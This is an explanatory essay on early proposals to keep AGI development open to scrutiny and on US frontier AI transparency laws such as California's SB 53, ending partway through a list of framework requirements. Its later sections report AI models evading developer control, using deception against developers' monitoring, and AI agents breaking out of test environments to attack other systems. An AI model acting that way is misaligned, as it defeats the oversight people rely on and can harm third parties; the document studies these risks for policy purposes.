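# Frontier AI Transparency Laws and Whistleblower Protections, and the Early Idea of Keeping AGI Development Open to View

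## What did early AGI thinkers mean by keeping AGI development open to view?

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish safety documents and report serious incidents, and some also protect employees who raise concerns. Governments began writing such rules in 2023, but the idea that advanced AI would be safer if outsiders could watch it being built is older. Between about 1998 and 2012, a novelist, an inventor of wearable cameras and several AI researchers each developed part of this idea. Some of their proposals resemble the later laws, but that does not show that any lawmaker had read them.

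To the AI researchers among them, artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. In *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, Calum Chace credits the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with coining the term in about 2004. An AGI that could do AI research might design a better successor, which might then design a better one still. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A hard takeoff lasts days or weeks, and a soft one lasts years. The difference matters for outside oversight because outsiders need time to react.

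### Looking back at the watchers

The oldest of these texts, *The Transparent Society* (1998) by the scientist and science-fiction author David Brin, has little to do with AI. It is about cameras, databases and the loss of privacy. In *Privacy and Power*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier summarizes Brin's argument that the government will watch citizens, citizens will watch the government, and people who know each other's secrets cannot easily use them as weapons. Schneier disagrees with the argument, granting it "a glossy appeal" but warning that readers could mistake it for a solution.

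Brin's premise is that laws against watching people do not work. The IAPP's *How Do We Stop Big Brother?* reports that he challenged anyone to name an elite that had ever let others take away its ability to watch. He thinks encryption and firewalls also fail, because people get round them. His remedy is for people to watch the elites in return, a principle he calls reciprocal accountability. In a talk on the Foresight Institute's *Transparent Society & Sousveillance* page, he defends it mainly as a way of catching mistakes. He said that about 90 per cent of society's error detection is flat and reciprocal, with people checking one another instead of waiting for declarations from the top. The figure is rhetorical rather than measured, but the point applies to AGI. Even well-meaning people at the top of a closed hierarchy make mistakes, and nobody below them is in a position to say so.

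The word for this kind of watching, *sousveillance*, comes from Steve Mann, an engineer who set out to record his whole life with wearable cameras as a doctoral student at MIT in the early 1990s (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2014). *Surveillance* is French for watching from above, which Mann (2012) describes as those on top watching those underneath. Mann replaced *sur* (over) with *sous* (under) to describe the public, or the people under observation, watching those who hold power. David Bollier, writing about two essays that Mann released in 2013, gives the example of citizens recording the police, a practice that exposed officers pepper-spraying Occupy protesters in the face at point-blank range. Brin has adopted the word too, and on his website's transparency page he says he wants citizens to insist that somebody supervise every watcher.

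Mann also applied the idea to machines. In *Surveillance (oversight), Sousveillance (undersight), and Metaveillance*, he shows a motion sensor from behind a plastic grille, with the numbers removed from its chips, as an example of "smart things" that watch people while revealing very little about themselves. He argues that a good link between person and machine lets the machine sense the person and lets the person tell what the machine is doing. To show what happens when people can't tell, he built a light switch that waits a random three to five seconds before responding and ignores about one press in ten. People press it, see nothing happen, and press again, which turns the light off before it has come on. A fuller manual would not help them, because the problem is that feedback arrives late or not at all.

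Brin saw that his proposal could let a majority use what it sees to force everyone else to conform. His only protection against this is a culture that dislikes nosiness more than oddity. The danger is smaller when people watch a company building AGI instead of their neighbours, but that openness has other drawbacks. The company could lose trade secrets, and a malicious reader could learn how to build the same thing.

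### Why AGI builders should answer to the public

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued for scrutinizing AGI projects in particular, without citing Brin or Mann. He wrote *Open Source AI* for a workshop at the first AGI conference, in March 2008. He feared that a small group might use AI to take dictatorial control over the rest of humanity, a scenario he thought people neglected.

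Hibbard bases his argument on the idea of an agent, someone who acts on behalf of others. Modern societies depend on specialists, who often decide things for people who cannot follow the details, as legislators do for voters and executives for shareholders. Any agent may serve himself at the expense of the people he represents. Hibbard calls this corruption, and he considers transparency an essential tool for preventing it. By transparency he means that the people represented learn of the agent's decisions and circumstances. He argues that superhuman AI will need extreme expertise and large resources, and will affect humanity more profoundly than any earlier technology. Its designers and resource managers therefore represent everyone, "whether they like it or not". Because neither law nor public opinion recognises this, they may feel no duty to the people they represent, and those who do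 will face intense temptation because the stakes are so high. Hibbard concludes that law and opinion must change, and that preventing corruption will then require transparency, which for him includes an open source design.

That last step, to open designs, is the weakest. Voters expect to know how a legislator voted and who paid for her campaign, and shareholders expect accounts, but neither group normally expects to see the working design of what its agent makes. Hibbard's definition covers decisions and circumstances, which a developer could disclose without releasing any code. He needs a further argument, about errors, to justify open designs.

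Goertzel and his colleague Joel Pitt favoured openness because they distrusted insiders. By June 2011, Goertzel led the open-source AGI project OpenCog, chaired the transhumanist organisation Humanity+ and advised the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of AI (Dambrot, 2011, *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*). In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) start from the view that developers can improve the odds of a "Friendly" AGI but cannot guarantee one. "Friendly" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI that acts with human benefit in mind. Several of the nine ways assume open development, which Goertzel and Pitt defend in a few paragraphs but do not list as one of the nine.

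In those paragraphs, Goertzel and Pitt are strongly sceptical of self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints", and would sooner rely on the collective intelligence of many people. They also doubt that secrecy keeps a dangerous technology in safe hands, because outsiders may seize a closed project by force, somebody may subvert its leaders, or a member may defect for power or reward or after a quarrel. They give little weight to any group's confidence that it is immune to these failures. Publication gives outsiders a chance to notice that a project's leaders have changed course, but it does not keep the technology from would-be thieves, who can use what has been published.

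### Many eyes on the design

Hibbard, Goertzel and Pitt all expected outsiders to find mistakes that insiders miss. Goertzel and Pitt cite Linus's law, the programmers' maxim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and observe that a closed project seldom gets as much criticism as a public codebase. They add that outside theorists need an actual design to find specific flaws.

Hibbard's version grew out of a dispute over Yudkowsky's hope of designing an AI whose friendliness people could prove mathematically. Shane Legg, another AI researcher, had produced a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove instead that the AI would keep its friendly intentions as it changed. Hibbard rejected this distinction, arguing that intentions have to take effect in the physical world, so a proof that constrains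 them must also be a proof about what the AI can achieve there. Without a guarantee, he argued, the next best approach is for as many intelligent people as possible to examine the design for flaws. He thought openness would still help if somebody found a proof, because proposed proofs often contain errors that publication brings out, and because a large community could verify that the real design meets the conditions the proof assumes.

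The evidence for this was thin, and Hibbard himself called it anecdotal. He had released Vis5D, a 3-D visualisation system, as open source in 1989, followed by two more systems. He reports that users were helpful and the mailing lists had no flame wars, while the community around a proprietary system in his own department had mistrust and technical problems. This evidence also came from harmless tools, and people might behave differently around a dangerous one.

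Public scrutiny also depends on whether outsiders can understand what they are shown. OpenCog stored part of its knowledge as explicit logic and stated its goals openly, so a reader of the design could hope to learn what the system was for. Goertzel and Pitt knew that other architectures would be harder to inspect. They say that a community of AGIs could correct one another's behaviour better if each could easily examine the others' minds, which favours explicit forms of knowledge. Today's leading models are neural networks whose abilities come from training, so outsiders can learn very little from their source code about what the models have learned. They would learn more from test results or from access to the model itself.

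### What an open design gives away

Hibbard conceded that open source AI might enable "malicious and incompetent people" to build harmful systems. He answered that benign and competent people should out-compete them, and that the good side's AIs should then stop the bad side's AIs. He thought AI would very likely appear first in a liberal democracy, where informed citizens keep government policy honest and the state has more technological resources than any other institution. Private companies have since built the leading models, so his answer now depends on their conduct more than he allowed for.

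Hibbard also addressed the comparison with nuclear and biological weapons, where secrecy has arguably benefited humanity. He argued that those weapons are useful only for killing and harming, and that an elite controlling them has reasons not to use them, because doing so destroys productive capacity and undermines the elite's legitimacy. An elite that uses AI selfishly loses no productive capacity, gains power, and can use the AI to stop anybody else from building one. He therefore considered secrecy more dangerous with AI than with those weapons. The argument is good for AI as an instrument of rule, but weaker for a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen, where Hibbard's own reasoning about weapons would seem to favour keeping the details private.

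Goertzel and Pitt also warn that terrorists or other malevolent people could copy an open project's code and develop it into something destructive. They take some comfort that the many terrorist groups today make little use of the openly available knowledge about many dangerous technologies. The reasons appear to be sociological, since people who join such groups tend not to be the ones who can turn public knowledge into working systems. Goertzel and Pitt say they cannot estimate how far this protection extends. It is an odd protection to rely on for AGI, because a capable AI would supply engineering skill to people who lack it. Goertzel had been less calm a few months earlier in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), where he asked readers to consider what a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training could do in league with terrorists. He started from the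 premise that technology lets people cause more and more damage with fewer resources and less intelligence.

The 2012 paper's preference for openness is modest. Goertzel and Pitt believe "intuitively" that the open approach is probably preferable, but they say that qualitative arguments exist on the other side and that nobody can balance the two rigorously. They also ask, without answering, whether some meaningful middle course exists between a top-secret installation and a project run like Linux, the open-source operating system. A rule that makes a developer publish its risk tests but lets it keep the model private would be one such course.

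### Law or voluntary openness

Hibbard's sharpest disagreement with Goertzel and Pitt concerns government, because he wanted AI regulated by law. According to his list of writings, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, in May 2006 he asked the organisers of the Singularity Summit to include an advocate of "regulating, but not banning, AI". In the 2008 paper he found the Singularity Institute's position puzzling, since its long-time leader wanted strict constraints on AI design but had expressed contempt for politics. Hibbard asked how anyone could enforce the constraints without the force of government. He hoped that politicians would take advice from bodies such as the US National Academies, and that open designs would reassure the public that the process included them and the experts they trust.

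Goertzel and Pitt thought effective government controls on AGI were very unlikely, both before and after what they call an AGI Sputnik moment, an achievement that makes the public and policy makers think useful human-level AGI is close. Before that moment, they argue, a ban would fail because ordinary AI is already too valuable and because nobody can say where ordinary AI ends and AGI begins. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise tests for progress towards AGI and had reached no definitive conclusions. After the Sputnik moment, some nations might ban the technology, but others would continue for the benefits, and negotiators would move more slowly than engineers. Foreign states would also find a secret AGI project much harder to detect than a nuclear test, which they can detect from a distance. If some nations broke a ban, people who cared less about ethics could build the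 first AGI.

Nearly all of these arguments are aimed at bans and deliberate slowdowns, which are much more restrictive than a duty to disclose. Two of them still apply to disclosure laws. First, any such law has to define which developers it covers, which raises the line-drawing problem again. Second, Goertzel and Pitt judged that after a Sputnik moment "monitoring AGI development would be next to impossible", and worried that regulation might drive projects underground, where nobody could see the dangers developing. If they were right, openness depends on developers choosing it, as OpenCog's did, and the projects the public has most reason to fear are the hardest to see. Hibbard's legal duty was meant for those projects, though he did not explain how a government would find them.

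### Goertzel on sousveillance

Goertzel knew Brin's ideas well and interviewed him for H+ Magazine in 2011. AI does not come up in the long exchange reprinted in Futurismic's *David Brin talks sousveillance*. Brin hopes that people who can all see one another will learn to focus on cheats and schemers and otherwise look away. Goertzel thinks this is one of several possible outcomes, along with a culture of endless spying and an uneasy mixture in which companies make their employees watch one another.

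Goertzel's *Cosmist Manifesto* has a chapter on sousveillance, *Happy Goldfish Bowl to You, to Me, to Everyone*, which takes its title from an Isaac Asimov story about a device that lets anyone spy on anyone. The chapter, which does not mention AI, defines sousveillance as "all seeing all", a broader idea than Mann's watching from below. Goertzel likes that it "lets the watched watch the watchers" but finds it hard to say whether it would do more good than harm.

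The clearest link between Goertzel's writing on AGI and Brin's idea of transparency is in the AI Nanny essay, but it runs in the opposite direction from Hibbard's proposal. The "nanny" is a hypothetical AGI somewhat smarter than people, connected to surveillance systems worldwide, with orders to block dangerous technologies and to hand over control within 200 years. Goertzel answers the objection that such surveillance would be too hard to build by recommending *The Transparent Society*, which argues that everybody will soon be able to see what everybody else is doing. Brin wanted citizens to watch the powerful, but Goertzel cites him to argue that a machine could watch the citizens. The essay also assumes that people will become less able to monitor technology development around the world, which would be a problem for any plan that relies on human observers. The 2012 paper returns to the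 nanny and raises doubts about how it could come to power ethically, but it does not use the word "sousveillance". Sousveillance of AGI laboratories is a fair combination of Brin's principle with Hibbard's argument about agents, but Goertzel does not combine them in these texts.

### The transparent AI petition

In March 2016, Hibbard and Goertzel started a petition for transparent AI with three co-authors and the Ethiopian firm iCog Labs. *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues, 2016) set out their reasons. They still wanted the world's computer scientists to hunt for vulnerabilities, as the Linux community does, but they now asked for transparency about what AI is used for as well as how it works. Knowing how AI is used would help the public respond. People could resist, alone or through politics, if they saw that an internet service was using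 AI to persuade them, and they could press for treaties if they knew of military uses. In a race, a group that feels it is falling behind may expose the public to risk. An informed public could act to prevent this, though a rival who learns the same facts may speed up.

Each of these cases depends on someone acting on what they see. The petition's critics returned to the older worry that open source AI would teach careless or ill-intentioned people to build dangerous systems, and Hibbard published a reply to them five days after the petition appeared. On a web page of references about open AI, Goertzel noted another weakness, which was that OpenAI, then a new and well-funded project that released its software openly, had not committed to staying open in the long term. Hibbard kept writing in favour of transparency for years, and his list includes a June 2025 entry on a call for AI transparency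 by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The entry is not evidence that Amodei had read Hibbard.

### Five questions

Five questions drawn from these texts apply to any scheme for keeping AI development open to view, whether it comes from a 2008 paper or a law now in force.

1. Who can look? Hibbard wanted a design that anyone who cared to could study. He also expected much of the public to rely on experts they trust, so a scheme that admits only qualified examiners would meet part of his aim.
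2. What can they see? It might be the conduct of the people in charge, the design of the system, the uses to which its owners put it, or only a document in which the developer describes these things.
3. When do they see it? An open-source project shows its work as it goes along. A report that comes out with the finished product shows work already done, and Mann's light switch is a small lesson in what late feedback does to people who are trying to stay in control.
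4. Can they check it? Hibbard wanted a community able to verify for itself that a design met the conditions of a proof. A reader who has only the developer's word cannot do that.
5. Can they act on it? A commenter under Futurismic's post put the difficulty to Brin's admirers by asking who enforces reciprocal accountability. Hibbard's answer was the law. In an open project, participants can at least correct the code themselves. Someone who reads a company's safety report and finds it alarming can do neither of these things alone, and needs a regulator, a court, a newspaper or a vote.

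## How did disclosure by AI developers become law?

Hibbard wanted the law to make AI developers open, but companies promised disclosure before legislatures required it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) says that in 2023 the Biden administration and the G7, a group of large democracies, secured voluntary commitments from companies to publish transparency reports. At a summit in Seoul the next year, developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which also emphasized public disclosure but reserved further detail for trusted parties such as a company's home government. President Biden also ordered developers to report their largest training runs, but his successor rescinded the order.

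The promises left a lot undisclosed. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on how much they told the public. On average, they scored 47 per cent for information about their models' risks and 31 per cent for information about what they were doing to reduce those risks. The promises also applied only to the companies that signed them, and no court could enforce them.

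### California's first attempt

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to switch off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power for training and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee development.

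The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, despite staunch resistance from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Anthropic was more favourable, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill picked out models by their cost and the computation used to train them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk setting. These objections, that the bill was both too narrow and too strict,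 are consistent only if the law should follow the risk of each use instead of the size of the model. Newsom accepted that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and might have to act without Congress, but he asked for a rule based on "empirical evidence and science".

The bill's co-sponsors thought that waiting for evidence was dangerous. In a press release from Senator Scott Wiener, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a gamble with public safety because catastrophic threats from AI might appear quickly.

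### What counted as evidence

Newsom asked three academics to lead a working group on the question. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and released its final report on 17 June. The report does not endorse any particular bill.

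Most importantly, Bommasani and colleagues widen what counts as evidence. They argue that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm, and they accept simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons alongside observed damage. They also address what an international panel of AI scientists had called the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt useless rules, but waiting may leave them unable to prevent the harm. Bommasani and colleagues propose a "trust but verify" approach, with rules that produce evidence. Developers should publish what they know about risks, independent evaluators should check it, the law should protect whistleblowers, and governments should collect reports of things that go wrong.

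Six historical cases support the advice, three of them as warnings. The designers of the early internet built it for a small, trusted community, and in 1988 a student's runaway program infected 5 to 10 per cent of connected machines within a day. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while paying for campaigns to cast doubt on the harm. Researchers at ExxonMobil forecast global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company's public statements stressed uncertainty. The other three cases, pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts, are meant to show that industries can prosper under regulation.

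Some respondents to the draft said the comparison was unfair because AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outside testing, which tobacco and oil companies did not. That is a reasonable complaint about motive, but Bommasani and colleagues disclaim any suggestion that AI companies share the motives of the companies in their cases. They assume only that developers know more about their products than anyone else does and have money at stake in what the public believes.

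### From liability to disclosure

On 9 July 2025, three weeks after the report appeared, Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt a smaller bill, SB 53, around its recommendations. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, describes the new duties as codifying what leading developers had already promised. The largest companies would have to publish their safety protocols and report the most serious incidents to the state. The bill kept its existing protections for whistleblowers and its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academic researchers and startups. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

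Wiener made several concessions to pass SB 53. Developers can be fined for breaking its rules, but the law creates no new liability for harm their models cause. It contains no shutdown requirement, no Board of Frontier Models and no duties for companies that rent out computing power. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that the third-party audits in SB 1047 were also dropped, and that Wiener predicted audits could return under California's next governor.

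In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) blames technology industry lobbying for the weakening. The experts' advice is a poor alternative explanation, at least for the audits, because the working group had called third-party risk assessment "essential". OpenAI and other companies raised concerns about SB 53, and Wiener said their opposition showed that the legislation was "actually doing something". But Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it.

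SB 53 also kept a scope based on size, the feature Newsom had criticised first. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The working group had advised against relying on training compute alone, and had warned that ordinary measures of company size could miss small but important developers such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the bill's findings, which ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation. But the obligations had shrunk, and a crude threshold is easier to accept when developers above it have to publish documents than when they are liable for a disaster.

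### Did the early proposals play any part?

The available evidence shows no influence from Brin, Hibbard or Goertzel on these laws, only a resemblance to their ideas. The working group's six cases come from the history of technology and consumer protection, not from writing about AGI. Its model for whistleblower protection is a 1989 federal statute, and its models for incident reporting include a confidential system that NASA runs for aviation. SB 53's findings credit the working group's report and testimony at legislative hearings.

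The resemblance is close in places, though. Bommasani and colleagues argue for independent evaluators partly because thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than any company employs, and their variety helps them find what insiders overlook. Hibbard also argued for many eyes, but he reached that position by different reasoning. In many cases, Bommasani and colleagues also prefer disclosure to the public rather than to officials alone, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm.

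Hibbard treated an open source design as part of transparency, while Bommasani and colleagues say that people often confuse openness with transparency. A developer can release a model for anyone to download and still say little about how it was made. In the 2024 index, developers who released their models this way disclosed more on average, but openness did not guarantee disclosure. Because it separated the two ideas, the working group could recommend public scrutiny without asking any company to give away its model, which avoids the misuse problem that troubled Goertzel and Pitt.

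### New York and Illinois

In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared California's SB 53 with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and a Michigan bill, and found that after the fight over SB 1047 state legislators had turned towards transparency and away from liability. New York's legislature passed RAISE in its 2025 session, but Governor Kathy Hochul had still not acted on it in mid-October, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. She signed it in December. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* says that New York "replicated" California's law, but this is too simple, because New York legislators already had their bill before them when SB 53 was still a draft. California may have influenced the final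 terms of RAISE, but the original idea did not come from there.

Illinois followed when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. KPMG (2026) describes the law as based on California's and New York's, with additional requirements. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports signs of a consensus in these laws and in similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. All of these laws and bills centre on published safety frameworks.

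KPMG and the GW Regulatory Studies Center suggest that the three state laws could become a national standard without an act of Congress, because developers are likely to follow the strictest common rules everywhere instead of running a different safety programme for each state. That would ease the burden on companies, but it would also let three states set policy for the other 47, which is a large part of what opponents dislike.

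### Too many rules, or too few?

The industry complains that state laws will multiply and conflict. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

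Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, gave a more concrete version of the patchwork argument at a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026. He cited online safety laws that require a service to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information it would need to do so, and he said that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Both are real problems, but neither has much to do with SB 53, which regulates a few very large developers. The 131 enacted laws cover AI of every kind. The patchwork argument is much weaker when applied to the three frontier laws, which are similar, though it would become stronger if each new state added its own definitions and deadlines.

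Other critics think the laws ask for too little, and the working group itself supplied the best grounds for this view. It warned of "transparency washing", in which disclosure takes the place of real change, and its history of tobacco contains an example. The first federal rule, in 1966, made cigarette companies print that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that line against stronger warnings while keeping what they knew to themselves. An AI developer that writes its own safety plan and publishes its own account of following it can more easily appear open without being so than the cigarette makers could, unless someone else can check.

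The main defence of SB 53 is that it was meant to gather evidence for later policy, not to be sufficient on its own. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report of November 2026. Since the law passed, they write, models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases, so risks that were hypothetical in 2025 are now documented. They want California to improve its ability to assess models, make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. The report's lead writer, Scott Singer, and co-author Cuéllar know the law well but are defending their own design, since Singer was also a lead writer of the working group's report and Cuéllar helped lead that group. Cuéllar now works at Anthropic.

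Their defence also depends on legislators reading the disclosures and using them to tighten the rules. A weak first law may then turn out to have been a sensible start. If Congress freezes state law first, states won't be able to act on the evidence.

### The fight over federal preemption

In mid-2025, Congress came close to preempting state AI rules, which means overriding them with federal law. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on such rules, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

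President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as preempted. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has replied at each stage that neither the president nor an agency can cancel state law.

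However, an administration can discourage a state without cancelling anything. In February 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah legislature, was sponsoring a bill with the same compute threshold as California's and the same combination of published plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". A Utah House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia has since won a seat in the state Senate and plans to reintroduce the bill.

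On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI. In return, large frontier developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). California had dropped this kind of outside check. The audit requirement and the limit on states would have expired together unless Congress renewed them.

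Few people liked the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze. Fiefia, one of the signers, later said that three years "is a lifetime in AI". The tobacco case partly supports their position, since the working group found that weak federal regulation had blocked stronger state action on smoking.

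Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53.

While that bill waited, the White House returned to voluntary commitments. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what it calls super intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord goes further than SB 53 in one respect, since SB 53 requires no external auditor. Trump called it "morally binding", but like the commitments of 2023, it cannot be enforced in court.

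The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of the Congress that meets in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. It would also replace the ban on state rules with "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it protects the public more than the federal law does. By the end of November she had published only a summary. The full text will have to specify who decides whether a state law is more protective. That could be hard to judge when, for example, one law requires faster incident reports and the other requires more detailed ones.

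## What must developers publish or report under the laws?

New York and Illinois now use almost the same definitions as California's SB 53, so most points about SB 53's wording apply to all three states. The European Union's AI Act covers many of the same companies on different terms.

### Who SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) classifies developers by model size and then by company size. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output and can be adapted to many different tasks, so the law does not cover a specialised model, however much computation went into it. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for the same gap.

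The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material change. A company that keeps training a smaller model can therefore cross the threshold after releasing it.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold, even if it never finishes the model or sells anything. It counts as a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold little last year is not large.

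Most of the duties fall on large developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents, respect its employees' right to raise alarms, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether these definitions still identify the developers at the frontier.

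### What counts as a catastrophe

Almost every duty in the law depends on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". The model must also be doing one of three things:

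- giving "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- "evading the control" of its developer or user

This definition is narrower than it looks. It requires a single incident, so it excludes harm that builds up over many small events. It probably also excludes an attack on a power grid in which a criminal directs the model through each step, however many people the attack hurts, because a human is supervising the model and the model is obeying its user.

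The legislature also excluded, among other things, lawful activity by the federal government, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and falls in share value. The most disputed exclusion will probably be the one for information that people can already find "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A developer could argue that its model only repeats what is in textbooks. The definition does not settle whether that defence works for a model that gathers scattered public facts, puts them in order and corrects the user's mistakes.

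### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Developers have to report a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event, each with its own condition:

- Somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this "results in death or bodily injury". The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.
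- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- The model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

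The deception clause is the only one that can apply before anyone has been harmed, so it comes closest to an early warning. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) overlooks it, describing the law as covering only deaths, injuries and realised catastrophes. The clause also leaves the most to the developer, which has to decide for itself whether its model's behaviour showed a material increase in risk.

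The other conditions are hard to meet. If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to tell the state. The developer also would not have to report a model that escaped its control without physically injuring anyone, unless the model had also deceived the developer or caused a billion-dollar disaster. Another definition in SB 53 does cover weight theft that causes only property loss, but it determines which employees the whistleblower rules protect, not what companies must report.

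The gap became a political problem in 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", CalMatters reported. The recommendations, released on 18 November, include widening incident reporting and letting the state order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature has not yet enacted them.

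### The framework

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework on its website. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten matters:

1. following national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices
2. setting thresholds for when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them
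3. reducing the risks that those tests reveal
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
7. protecting unreleased weights from theft or tampering
8. identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them
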